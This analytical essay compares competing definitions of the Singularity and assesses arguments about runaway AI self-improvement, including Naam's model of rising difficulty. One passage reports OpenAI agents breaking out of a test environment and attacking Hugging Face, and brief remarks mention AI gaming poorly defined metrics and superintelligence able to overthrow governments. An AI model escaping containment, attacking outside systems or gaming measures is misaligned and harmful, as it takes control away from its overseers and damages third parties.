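By 2007 people were using "Singularity" for quite different claims. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools of thought, each with a moderate "core claim" and a much bolder "strong claim."

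| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide to the future. | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict with fair precision when new technologies, including AI, will arrive. |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past. | Predicting a superhuman mind takes a mind at least as smart, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable. |
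| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still. | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and superintelligence soon follows. |

The core claims support one another. Accelerating technology makes it more likely that someone will improve on human intelligence, and smarter minds would speed technology up further.

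The strong claims conflict with one another. Yudkowsky's example is a person who extends Moore's Law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. If superhuman minds are absolutely unpredictable, nobody can know how the curve continues. If they start an intelligence explosion, progress will run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, and the old curve will be far too low. Kurzweil extrapolates in this way when he forecasts that nonbiological intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence by the end of the century.

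Kurzweil could reply that his curves already include the feedback, because engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades and the trend stayed smooth. But the engineers' own brains stayed the same throughout. An AI that replaced them would remove the one part of the loop that had never sped up, so the smooth trend is weak evidence of what would happen next.

Yudkowsky compares the strong version of the explosion to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads to 0.9 further ones on average, a single improvement produces ten in all (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), and then the process dies out. If the average is above 1, the process sustains itself but can still be slow. If each improvement leads to 1.01 others and a round takes a month, the number of improvements per round takes almost six years to double. The prediction of a rapid takeoff therefore also depends on short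 rounds, which is why the speed of transistors matters so much to Yudkowsky's argument.

Yudkowsky also objected to definitions that came without an argument. An old FAQ from the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, defined the Singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. He asked what would follow from reaching that point. The definition is also hard to apply, because nobody could recognise the moment until the slowdown had begun.

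### "Digital minds, period"

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (2014), Naam complained that the word "Singularity" had weakened. A decade earlier, most definitions he saw involved a hard takeoff or an event horizon, but by 2014 people mostly meant "the creation of digital minds, period". He believed such minds were possible and that a sentient, self-motivated one with human-level reasoning would be "a big deal". He wouldn't call its arrival a Singularity, though, because it involves no division by zero, no horizon that people can't see past and no vertical asymptote.

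The last of these tests is stricter than Vinge's or Kurzweil's, since neither expects anything to become infinite. Naam's main point holds without that test. If the existence of a digital mind is enough to count as the Singularity, people can declare that it has happened while Good's argument for an explosion remains untested.

Naam traced much of the change to Kurzweil's books and talks. That is only partly fair, because Kurzweil had said that human-level AI was not the Singularity. Some of the weakening came from other people's retellings. Futurism's article, for example, quotes his definition, in which we multiply our intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI, but then explains the Singularity as the point when technology leads to "machines smarter than human beings".

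### People who say it has begun

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, went further in *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), which begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He added that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, and that so far this was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took the horizon to mean the point when AI begins to improve itself, and reported a heated debate on social media.

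Altman seems to use "horizon" to mean a point of no return rather than Vinge's limit on foresight, since anyone who had crossed that limit should find the world baffling. His usage fits the physics well enough, because a traveller falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing unusual while crossing its horizon. But the traveller wouldn't survive what comes after, and critics doubted the word "gentle" more than "singularity". In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz accused Altman of trying to convince people that everything would be fine when the default was the opposite.

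In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman said on a podcast soon afterwards, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances, including the attack.

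Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group, a consultancy, disagreed. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the Singularity would require people to lose control of an AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself. The agents had pursued a task that people gave them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson was using yet another definition of the Singularity. Good's intelligence explosion could happen under full human control if the machines were docile, and an AI could escape without getting any better at AI research. The attack is therefore worrying evidence about control, but it provides little evidence about an intelligence explosion.

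Quiroz-Gutierrez also notes a problem with Altman's gradual version. If the Singularity begins while people are in charge and daily life seems normal, every new AI capability can count as a sign that it has arrived, and it is hard to say what would count as evidence that it hasn't.

Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, argued in 2026 that superhuman AI "is certainly here". One of his examples was an AI model that had just disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, an open problem in mathematics for 87 years. But he wrote that "the world remains much the same". People still commute, sit in front of computers and collect paychecks. Productivity growth is decent but not amazing, and long-distance trucking employs slightly more people than it did a decade ago.

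Smith writes that not much has changed "since we entered the intelligence explosion". He quotes the investor Clifford Sosin, who agrees that superintelligence has arrived but adds, "No takeoff. No explosion." Both men describe roughly the same facts, so they disagree mostly about the label. Sosin suggests talking to Anthropic's model Fable 5 for an hour and then asking whether it is smarter than your ten smartest friends. This standard is much easier to meet than the usual definition of superintelligence. Smith concedes that people still do some mental tasks better, though he expects those advantages to disappear quickly.

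Ordinary daily life is only weak evidence against an intelligence explosion. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom Smith also quotes, blames governance and other "frictions" for AI's slow economic effect, and these could hold back the economy even while AI research accelerated. But Kurzweil's 2005 definition of the Singularity requires technology to have transformed human life irreversibly, so ordinary commutes and paychecks are strong evidence that the Singularity he defined hasn't come.

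### Five kinds of self-improvement

"Recursive self-improvement" has become just as elastic. Ord credits the term to Yudkowsky in 2001 and uses it very broadly. In a 2026 guest post on Smith's blog, Naam complains that people use it for everything from tools that help researchers to an AI that bootstraps itself to incomprehensible intelligence. He divides this range into five types:

- **Type 1** is AI that makes human researchers more productive.
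- **Types 2 to 4** are increasingly autonomous kinds of self-improvement, which still face diminishing returns.
- **Type 5** is a runaway loop that leads to superintelligence, and it needs accelerating returns.

Naam sees real progress on Types 1 and 2, because AI helps researchers and engineers at AI companies, and powerful models can train and improve smaller ones. He found no clear evidence of Type 3 and even less of Type 4, although the Chinese company Alibaba had just made strong claims about Type 3. He expects autonomous self-improvement eventually, but doubts it will lead to Type 5 without a major conceptual breakthrough.

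On this scale, Altman's takeoff could have started in 2025 as Type 1 without any sign of Type 5. Naam makes a similar distinction for superintelligence. He accepts that a narrow form already exists in games such as chess and Go, and is appearing in formal mathematics, where computers can check the answers. But he argues that superhuman skill at mathematics doesn't automatically bring superhuman judgment about everything else.

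The scale combines two separate properties. The first four types differ in how much AI does by itself, while Type 5 adds a claim about returns. A company could automate all its research and still see progress slow. In principle, returns could also accelerate while people were still doing part of the work, but Naam's scale does not include this case. He mentions a similar four-level scheme from Weco and refers readers to a guide by the economist Tom Cunningham for the full range of meanings. With so many meanings in use, readers learn little from an announcement that self-improvement has begun unless they also know how much of the work AI does and whether each gain is larger or smaller than the last.

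### The definitions compared

| Definition | Author | Trigger | Date | Met by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human affairs can't continue in their familiar form | Von Neumann, as Ulam recalled (1958) | Ever faster technological progress | None | Probably not, though he set no threshold |
| Machines design better machines and leave human intelligence far behind | Good (1965) | A machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity | Probably the twentieth century | No |
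| Minds arrive whose actions people can't foresee | Vinge (1993) | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Disputed; AI beats people in some fields but not in all |
| Change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly | Kurzweil (2005) | Machines redesign themselves too fast for unenhanced people to follow | 2045 | No |
| Each improvement triggers more than one other | Yudkowsky (2007), strong claim | Minds smarter than the smartest humans | None | Nobody has shown it |
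| Digital minds exist | Popular usage, as Naam described it (2014) | A sentient digital mind with human-level reasoning | None | Disputed; reasoning is close in many fields, sentience is unknown |
| Human minds merge with AI and expand millions-fold | Kurzweil (2024) | Connections between brains and the cloud | 2045 | No |
| A gradual takeoff during which life still seems normal | Altman (2025) | AI that keeps improving while each new ability becomes routine | Under way by June 2025 | Yes, according to Altman, but he gives no test it could fail |
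| People lose control of an AI with its own goals | Jackson, in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) | An AI that escapes and can sustain itself | None | No, according to Jackson |
| A runaway loop to superintelligence (Type 5) | Naam (2026) | Accelerating returns to AI research | None | No, according to Naam |

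## The case that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace

Good's argument started from a machine that surpasses every person at everything. People who expect a runaway today start from something more modest, an AI that does AI research about as well as the people who now do it. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI systems will soon be able to do nearly all the work of AI research.
2. A company with such a system can run far more copies of it than it has human researchers, and each copy works faster than a person.
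3. The copies' discoveries go into the next system, so the next automated researchers are smarter, faster or cheaper to run.
4. Each round adds enough research ability to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next round.

The first two premises imply only a big jump in the speed of progress. A company whose research effort rose a hundredfold and stayed there would progress rapidly for a while, then slow down as the easy discoveries ran out. Runaway improvement also requires premises 3 and 4. The claim that it will happen soon rests mostly on premise 1.

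### How much of AI research is engineering?

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in May 2026 that most AI research is "meat and potatoes" engineering, such as scaling models up, debugging and adjusting parameters. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* summarises his evidence. In one Anthropic test, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of 2.9 times in May 2025, and by April 2026 the figure was 52 times. A human researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speed-up. AI systems did less well at fine-tuning other models, where the best got about half the human score, and none has produced an idea as important as the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. Clark put the chance that an AI will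 train a more powerful successor with no human involved at 30% by 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028.

*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* lists what a reader has to believe to find this plausible. Much of AI research has to be reducible to software engineering, the models have to be highly competent, though not necessarily geniuses, and AI companies have to be telling the truth about how much of their code AI writes. Outsiders can't easily check the last of these. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the public can't see most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

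The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy spent months tuning a training setup for GPT-2, an early language model, then let an AI agent work on it for one night. The agent found adjustments he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*. He concluded that researchers should remove themselves from the process wherever success can be measured objectively. But he doubts that the models' gains will carry over smoothly to work that is harder to measure: "Anything that feels softer is, like, worse."

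### Patel's comparison with mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, thinks AI research is mostly a measurable field rather than a soft one. Early in 2026 he expected superintelligence to be most of a decade away. By November he expected it by 2030 and possibly in 2027, as he explains in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026).

Progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in the field, in 88 hours. Models made similar progress in competitive programming. Patel thinks this happened because computers can check the answers in both fields, so a model can practise thousands of times and learn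 from each result. He argues that AI research also allows this kind of practice, since a computer can test whether a new training method makes a model better at predicting text it hasn't seen.

Ord objects that AI is automating proof, which is only one part of mathematics, and that there is very little evidence it can come up with powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less for AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, so inventing group theory was worth more than settling any number of obscure conjectures. AI companies want models that are smarter or cheaper to train, and they don't much care about the theory. An AI that can test thousands of plausible tweaks is therefore more useful to them than to mathematicians.

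Patel's example is the transformer, introduced in 2017. Many researchers already knew that attention, its central mechanism, could help with parallel training and with passing information across long texts. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, thinks somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If he's right, persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields would have been enough, and current models have plenty of both. But this looks easier in hindsight than it was, because researchers in 2015 had many other promising combinations to try and didn't know which would work.

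Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, argues that defining a good measure is the hard part, because AI systems learn to game bad ones. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that good measures already exist. He suggests testing how well an AI predicts unseen text, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how quickly one trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He adds that advances in one area of AI tend to spread to others. The transformer was built for translation but turned out to be good at generating images, and the first reasoning models were trained on school mathematics and simple coding before they proved useful in many other fields.

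Wu also thinks Patel is too quick to assume that AI will produce the necessary data. Patel replies with a study he did with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. They compared public training datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) than better architectures did. The data had improved mainly because people got better at filtering it and at generating artificial text. Machine-learning researchers can do both without expertise in any other field, so an automated researcher might be able to as well.

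This is a good answer for pre-training but a weaker one for skills such as running a company, which nobody knows how to score automatically. AI can practise research at scale, but the comparison with mathematics leaves out that each attempt takes far more time and computing power than an attempt at a proof. A computer can check a formal proof quickly and with little computing power. A training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and finding out can take a training run of several months.

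### Copies that never go home

Human researchers take decades to train and can't be copied, whereas an automated researcher would need training only once, and the company could then run as many copies as its chips allow. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates that, shortly after AI can do all of AI research, automated researchers could outnumber today's leading human researchers by orders of magnitude.

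Each copy would also do more work than a person. Patel estimates the difference at roughly 50 times per week, because today's AIs work at about 10 times human speed and automated researchers would also work nights and weekends. A 168-hour week is 4.2 times a 40-hour working week, which gives 42 times, and reaching 50 requires assuming that people work about 34 hours. On either figure, a thousand automated researchers would do as many hours' worth of work as 40,000 to 50,000 people.

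However, more hours of work don't necessarily produce more discoveries. Fifty thousand people can't all work usefully on the same problem, and they would also need chips for their experiments. Large groups of agents face both limits, which sceptics emphasise.

### Returns on reinvested intelligence

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) addresses premises 3 and 4. Yudkowsky asked what an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to become more intelligent, by acquiring more computing power, running faster or improving its own algorithms. He called this gain the return on cognitive reinvestment and described three possibilities for it.

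In the first, the "intelligence fizzle", each gain takes exponentially more work than the last. Suppose improvement grows with the logarithm of the work put in, so that a million units of work produce an improvement of 6. If the AI adds those 6 units to its effort and tries again, the improvement is 6.000003. Millions of copies of von Neumann would then achieve only slightly more than one copy, and companies might not find them worth building.

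In the second, "intelligence combustion", AI joins an economy that already reinvests its discoveries and has grown roughly exponentially for decades. Growth speeds up gradually as machines take over more of the thinking. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Robin Hanson, who expected the world economy to eventually double every one to twelve months. That growth would be extraordinary, but people would have some time to react.

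The third is the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's main reply to the combustion view is that people could never use the gains from farming, science or computers to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, but an AI could make the equivalent changes to itself. Forecasts based on human economic history should therefore underestimate how fast an AI improves. This reply resembles the objection to Kurzweil's smooth curves.

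He drew his evidence against a fizzle from human evolution. If intelligence took exponentially more effort to improve, natural selection should have needed far longer for each successive step. But the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* each took very roughly two million years. Natural selection also didn't get better at improving intelligence along the way, whereas a self-improving AI would.

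Yudkowsky called this short version "incredibly oversimplified", and time is a poor measure of effort, because selection for intelligence may have grown stronger. The argument is evidence against a fizzle, at least between apes and humans, but much weaker evidence for a runaway. Suppose constant selection raised intelligence by equal amounts in equal times. An AI whose research effort grows in proportion to its intelligence would then improve exponentially, with p = 1 in the growth equation. If selection instead raised intelligence by equal percentages, p would be 2 and the growth curve would have a vertical asymptote. We can't tell from fossils which is right, because nobody has a scale for the intelligence of *Homo erectus*.

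Yudkowsky also returned to the nuclear chain reaction, this time to show how much delays matter. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because the reaction would have died out without the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that appeared only after a delay. If each neutron had led to 1.0006 new ones without counting the delayed ones, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast. An AI that can improve by rewriting its software likewise gets its returns much sooner than one that has to wait for a new chip factory, though Yudkowsky didn't claim that minds behave like uranium.

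### Three loops with different delays

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops with very different delays. The last column of the table shows how much each loop could increase effective compute (computing power adjusted for how efficiently software uses it) before it reaches physical limits. In recent years, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced an improvement in ability about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

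| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates, with earlier loops included | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and training methods | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | About 10^13 times |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips | Many months to make a new stock of chips | About 75% | A further 10^6 times |
| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories, using robots | Years to build a factory | About 90% | A further 10^5 times, or 10^14 with all the Sun's energy |

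Davidson and colleagues expect the software loop to close first, meaning that AI will take over all the work in that loop before the other two. Software work needs no physical labour, and AI companies can watch their own staff do it and generate the training data themselves. The software loop's short delay also gives them the strongest reason to start there. Chip design is also done on computers, but much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at companies that don't build AI, and someone has to test the results in the physical world. Chip production comes last because it needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly compared with other areas of AI.

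The odds in the table are the authors' judgments, based partly on past returns to research, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. Even so, people who think an explosion is quite likely give the software loop only about an even chance of accelerating by itself. If it doesn't, the other two loops might still produce a runaway. If twice as many robots can build new robots twice as fast, their number already grows exponentially, and any improvement in their design makes growth faster than exponential. But this kind of explosion would require building factories, so it would probably be less sudden. Poor returns to software research would therefore be stronger evidence against a fast takeoff than against any explosion at all.

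### How likely do believers think it is?

Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the speed-up METR measured at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A doubling in the pace of progress supports premises 1 and 3, because AI is already helping to build better AI, but the speed-up can compound only if premise 4 is also true.

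Even Christiano, who once predicted a slow takeoff, now takes very short timelines seriously. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes Patel's summary of his view that, without any slowdown, there is a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind the AI 2027 scenario, gives a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AIs better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, his opponent in the debate, says about 20%. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that either number is high enough to need a plan.

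### Byrnes's other route

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI alignment, also expects a sudden jump, but his argument uses none of the four premises. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that large language models will never become superintelligent. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet, and that language models make up for lacking it with huge amounts of computing power and engineering.

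His evidence is the human brain. Its basic design has to be simple enough to fit in a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans invented farming, computers and rockets using this one design, without modification. Byrnes believes the cortex is a mostly uniform learning algorithm, and notes that nobody knows how it works. So there is at least one powerful learning method that AI researchers haven't found.

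He guesses that human-level AI based on such a method could be trained and run on a single gaming graphics card. Once the method did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research, compared with millions for the same gap in the AI 2027 scenario. Thirty people could do 30 person-years of work in a year, so takeoff would be very fast even if no AI helped to improve itself.

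Critics usually reply that somebody would have found such a valuable idea by now. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare where there is a lot of money to make, but he points out that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases. His stronger answer is that the brain shows an undiscovered method exists. The brain doesn't show that the method would need little computing power on chips, or that researchers will find all of it at once. They might discover it in pieces over decades, with each piece making existing systems a little better.

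We can learn very little about this route from current trends. Byrnes's forecast would be unaffected if progress in language models stalled, and the rapid progress of 2026 doesn't support it either. The discovery might come from a few researchers with small experimental models whose results look unimpressive until shortly before the jump, which makes his forecast hard to test in advance. He also isn't forecasting an imminent explosion, since he guesses that AI of this kind is "probably 5–25 years" away.

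### Which premise do sceptics deny?

Some sceptics deny premise 1, that AI can do the research. A Princeton-led team gave AI agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents had proposed promising directions but dropped them after weak tests, and they didn't change course when their own reviews found problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* says that the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and that people remain central to the work. These objections describe what agents can do now, so they count against "soon" more than against the premise itself.

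Critics who question how much swarms of agents can achieve, or whether there are enough chips for their experiments, dispute premise 2. They agree that companies can make many copies of an agent, but expect a thousand copies to achieve much less than a thousand times as much as one.

People who argue that intelligence isn't a single quantity are questioning premise 3. A system can get better at the tasks its designers measure without getting better at the judgment needed for the next advance.

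Most of the long-running dispute is about premise 4. Naam calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He had earlier disputed the premise by arguing that each smarter mind is much harder to build, and Paul Allen disputed it with his complexity brake argument.

A reader could also accept all four premises and still doubt that superintelligence will follow quickly. Automated researchers might become superb at AI research even if no company has the data an AI would need to practise most other jobs. Patel's assumption that better AI research soon makes AI better at everything would then be wrong.

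None of these objections applies to Byrnes's argument. To rebut it, a sceptic would have to argue that intelligence has no simple core, or that researchers will discover that core too gradually to cause a sudden jump.

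## Naam's argument that each smarter mind is harder to build

Ramez Naam attacked the fourth premise, that each round of self-improvement outweighs the growing difficulty of the next, in two guest posts on the blog of the science fiction writer Charlie Stross. Both had appeared by 15 February 2014, when SelfAwarePatterns' *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014) recommended them. Naam thought a Singularity was a long way off, although people assumed he expected one in his lifetime because he writes science fiction about brain implants and uploaded minds and taught at Singularity University. His main reason for thinking it was distant was mathematical.

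### The analogy with chemistry

Vinge claimed that smarter minds would create even smarter ones in less and less time. Naam called this "almost certainly wrong" because most interesting problems don't scale linearly, meaning that doubling the size of the problem doesn't just double the work.

Naam's example was computational chemistry, which began in the 1950s. Since then, the computing power a dollar buys has grown trillions of times, but it is still hard to simulate how a drug behaves in the body. An exact answer requires solving the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, and the work grows so steeply with the number of electrons that hardly anyone tries it for more than a few. Chemists use approximations instead, but even the fastest and least accurate of these take work proportional to N², where N is the size of the system. A computer a trillion times as powerful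 can therefore handle a system only a million times as large. If the work doubled with every added electron, the same computer could handle only about 40 more electrons.

The second essay, which the essayist Gwern quotes at length in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, applies this to minds. Naam thought that doubling a mind's intelligence would probably more than double the work of creating it. That work might grow with the square or cube of the intelligence, or even exponentially.

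The analogy is a reason to doubt that difficulty rises only linearly, but not a basis for estimating how fast it rises. In chemistry, N describes a physical system, and the laws of physics determine how the work grows with N. Nobody has a comparable theory for the work of designing a mind, and Naam offered no measurements in 2014.

### The worked example

As a formula, Naam's claim is that building a mind of intelligence I takes effort proportional to I^k, where k is the difficulty exponent. Naam's example uses k = 2, so a mind twice as intelligent takes four times the effort.

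1. A human team with a combined ability of 1 builds an AI with an intelligence of 2. This takes 2², or 4, units of effort.
2. The AI is twice as able as the team, so it does 8 units of work in the same time.
3. Those 8 units are enough for a mind of √8, or 2.83, which is about 40% more intelligent than the AI that built it.
4. The new mind does 11.3 units of work and builds one of 3.36, a gain of 19%. The next reaches 3.67, a gain of 9%.

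Each mind builds one whose intelligence is 2 times the square root of its own. The sequence approaches 4 but never passes it, because a mind of intelligence 4 does 16 units of work, exactly enough to build another mind of intelligence 4. The first AI's descendants therefore never become more than twice as intelligent as it was, and Naam concluded that this is not a takeoff.

The original post said that the AI could design a successor "only 70% as intelligent as itself". Since 1/√2 is about 0.71, Naam had evidently divided by the square root of 2 when he should have multiplied, and the version on his own website has the correct figure of 40% more intelligent. Gwern rightly objected to the original figure, because an AI could always equal itself by making a copy, but the corrected example avoids this problem.

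Paul Baumbart, a reader of Naam's, plotted how intelligence would grow under several assumptions about how the difficulty of building smarter minds increases. He defined intelligence as the ability to do AI research and assumed, like Naam, that a mind with an intelligence of 1 could create a mind with an intelligence of 2. According to Naam, intelligence took off only if difficulty rose linearly or very nearly so. Exponential difficulty produced the lowest curve, and Naam thought it "not at all unlikely" that the difficulty of building intelligence was exponential. He added that the curves included hardware improvements the AI brought about itself, but not those that would have happened anyway.

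### How close to linear is close enough?

Naam's formula lets us calculate what "very nearly" means, though the figures below extend his example and are not his own. For any k, a mind of intelligence I builds one of intelligence 2 × I^(1/k). The ceiling is the level at which a mind can only build its equal, which is 2^(k/(k − 1)).

| Generation | k = 1 | k = 1.1 | k = 1.2 | k = 1.5 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
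| Human team | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.76 | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.83 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.66 | 5.77 | 4.32 | 3.36 |
| 5 | 32 | 18.0 | 12.0 | 6.08 | 3.83 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 108 | 32.7 | 7.72 | 3.99 |
| Ceiling | None | 2,048 | 64 | 8 | 4 |

Small changes in k make an enormous difference to the ceiling. At k = 2, the AI's descendants end up at twice its intelligence, but at k = 1.1 they end up at about a thousand times its intelligence. Naam is right that both sequences converge, but anyone living through them would find them completely different. The ceiling is also hard to detect from the early generations. By the third generation, the sequence for k = 1.1 has reached 6.66, which is still fairly close to the 8 of a sequence with no ceiling.

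The ceiling also depends on the size of the first jump. Naam supposed that the team builds an AI twice as able as itself. At k = 2 the ceiling is the square of the first jump, so a team that builds an AI ten times as able as itself gets a ceiling of 100, and a team that manages a 10% improvement gets 1.21. Doubling was a generous assumption by Naam's own standards, since he thought the first smarter-than-human AI would be far less capable than all the people and computers that helped build it.

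### Where the ceiling comes from

The ceiling depends on k and on the assumptions that every generation gets the same amount of time as the first and that each one starts from nothing.

Suppose the human team took a year, and each later generation takes as long as it needs to double the intelligence of the last. At k = 2, building a mind of intelligence 4 takes 16 units of effort. The AI of intelligence 2 does 8 units per year, so it needs two years. The next doubling takes four years and the one after that takes eight. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, but the doublings never stop. Intelligence is 2 after one year, 4 after three, 8 after seven and 16 after fifteen, so it grows by an average of one unit per year. Gwern made the same point about computing: each doubling may require steeply more resources, but that doesn't give us a reason to expect intelligence to stop at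 a finite limit.

It is also unrealistic to assume that each generation starts from nothing. Researchers keep their predecessors' code, data and results, and an AI would too. If each generation in Naam's example adds its work to everything done before, the first four intelligence levels at k = 2 become 2, 3.46, 5.08 and 6.80. The tenth generation reaches 17.8, compared with 3.99 in the original, and later generations gain close to 2 units each.

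The same idea works when improvement is continuous. Let I^k be the total amount of work that has gone into a mind of intelligence I. That total grows at a rate of I, because the mind does the work and a more intelligent mind does more of it. By the chain rule, the total also grows at a rate of k × I^(k − 1) × dI/dt. Setting the two equal gives

dI/dt = I^(2 − k) / k

This is the growth equation from the start, with p = 2 − k. Here is what it gives for different exponents:

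- **k = 3:** Growth slows down but never stops. In the long run, intelligence rises with the square root of time.
- **k = 2:** The right side is always 1/2, so intelligence grows at a steady rate without a ceiling.
- **k = 1.5:** Growth keeps speeding up, but less than exponentially.
- **k = 1:** Growth is exponential.
- **k below 1:** Growth is faster than exponential and has a vertical asymptote.

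Naam's central claim still holds after the change. In all these versions, a runaway requires k to be below 1, so there can be no runaway if each smarter mind is more than proportionally harder to build, as long as the mind's own growing ability is the only thing that speeds up the research. But the model no longer implies his ceiling, so a critic of runaways can't use it to argue that AI will stop at twice the ability of the first automated researcher.

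If I measures software efficiency, the exponent k also determines the returns to research, r. Doubling the total work multiplies I by 2^(1/k), so r is 1/k, and a k below 1 means an r above 1. People who expect acceleration therefore disagree with Naam about the value of k. The p of 1.39 that Chan and colleagues used corresponds to a k of about 0.6.

A ceiling could still exist for other reasons. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several, including the limits of silicon chips, of neural networks and of the available training data, which lacks much of what people know but never put into words. Progress might also stall because the system becomes too large or complicated to improve. These limits would apply even if k were low, and they could lie far above human ability or only slightly above it.

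Ord also warns against assuming that a single exponent holds throughout. Whether growth eventually has an asymptote depends on the returns at every future level of ability, so measurements over a limited range can't settle it. The exponent could be 0.8 while easy improvements last and 1.5 afterwards, which would give a burst of acceleration followed by a long slowdown. It could also fall if a new method made research easier after a difficult period. Naam and his opponents both treat k as constant for simplicity.

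### Intel as a superhuman designer

Naam's second argument in the first essay is based on corporations. He wrote that they are already entities with far more than human intelligence, and that many of them work on making themselves more intelligent. Intel used the brainpower of tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, then used those processors and better design software to create the next generation. This feedback loop helped drive Moore's Law, but the time for each doubling seemed to stay roughly constant. Intel's example suggests that a superhuman designer improving its own tools isn't enough for a takeoff.

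A commenter on SelfAwarePatterns thought the Intel example contradicted Naam's own argument, because it implied that Intel's collective intelligence was growing exponentially. The objection has merit, since k = 1 would produce a constant doubling time, whereas the gains in the worked example shrink from 41% to 19% to 9%. Taken at face value, Intel's growth is evidence against both a ceiling and a runaway.

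But Ord notes that Moore's Law also needed more and more labour and capital to keep going. If chips improved at a constant percentage rate only because the industry kept adding engineers and money, Intel's loop would have slowed without those additions. This supports Naam's view that the difficulty of designing chips rises faster than the design ability that better chips provide.

The Intel example still leaves open what happens when machines do all the design work. As with Kurzweil's smooth curves, faster processors didn't make the engineers faster. Suppose computers do a fifth of the work in a ten-year project and people do the rest. Even infinitely fast computers would only shorten the project to eight years. Under these conditions, Intel wouldn't have taken off even if k had been well below 1. The example shows that a loop with slow human steps doesn't run away. Believers in an intelligence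 explosion already accept this, since their argument starts when AI can do nearly all the work. Intel also couldn't copy its best chip designer or make its whole staff smarter overnight, so it is a weak stand-in for a company whose researchers are AIs.

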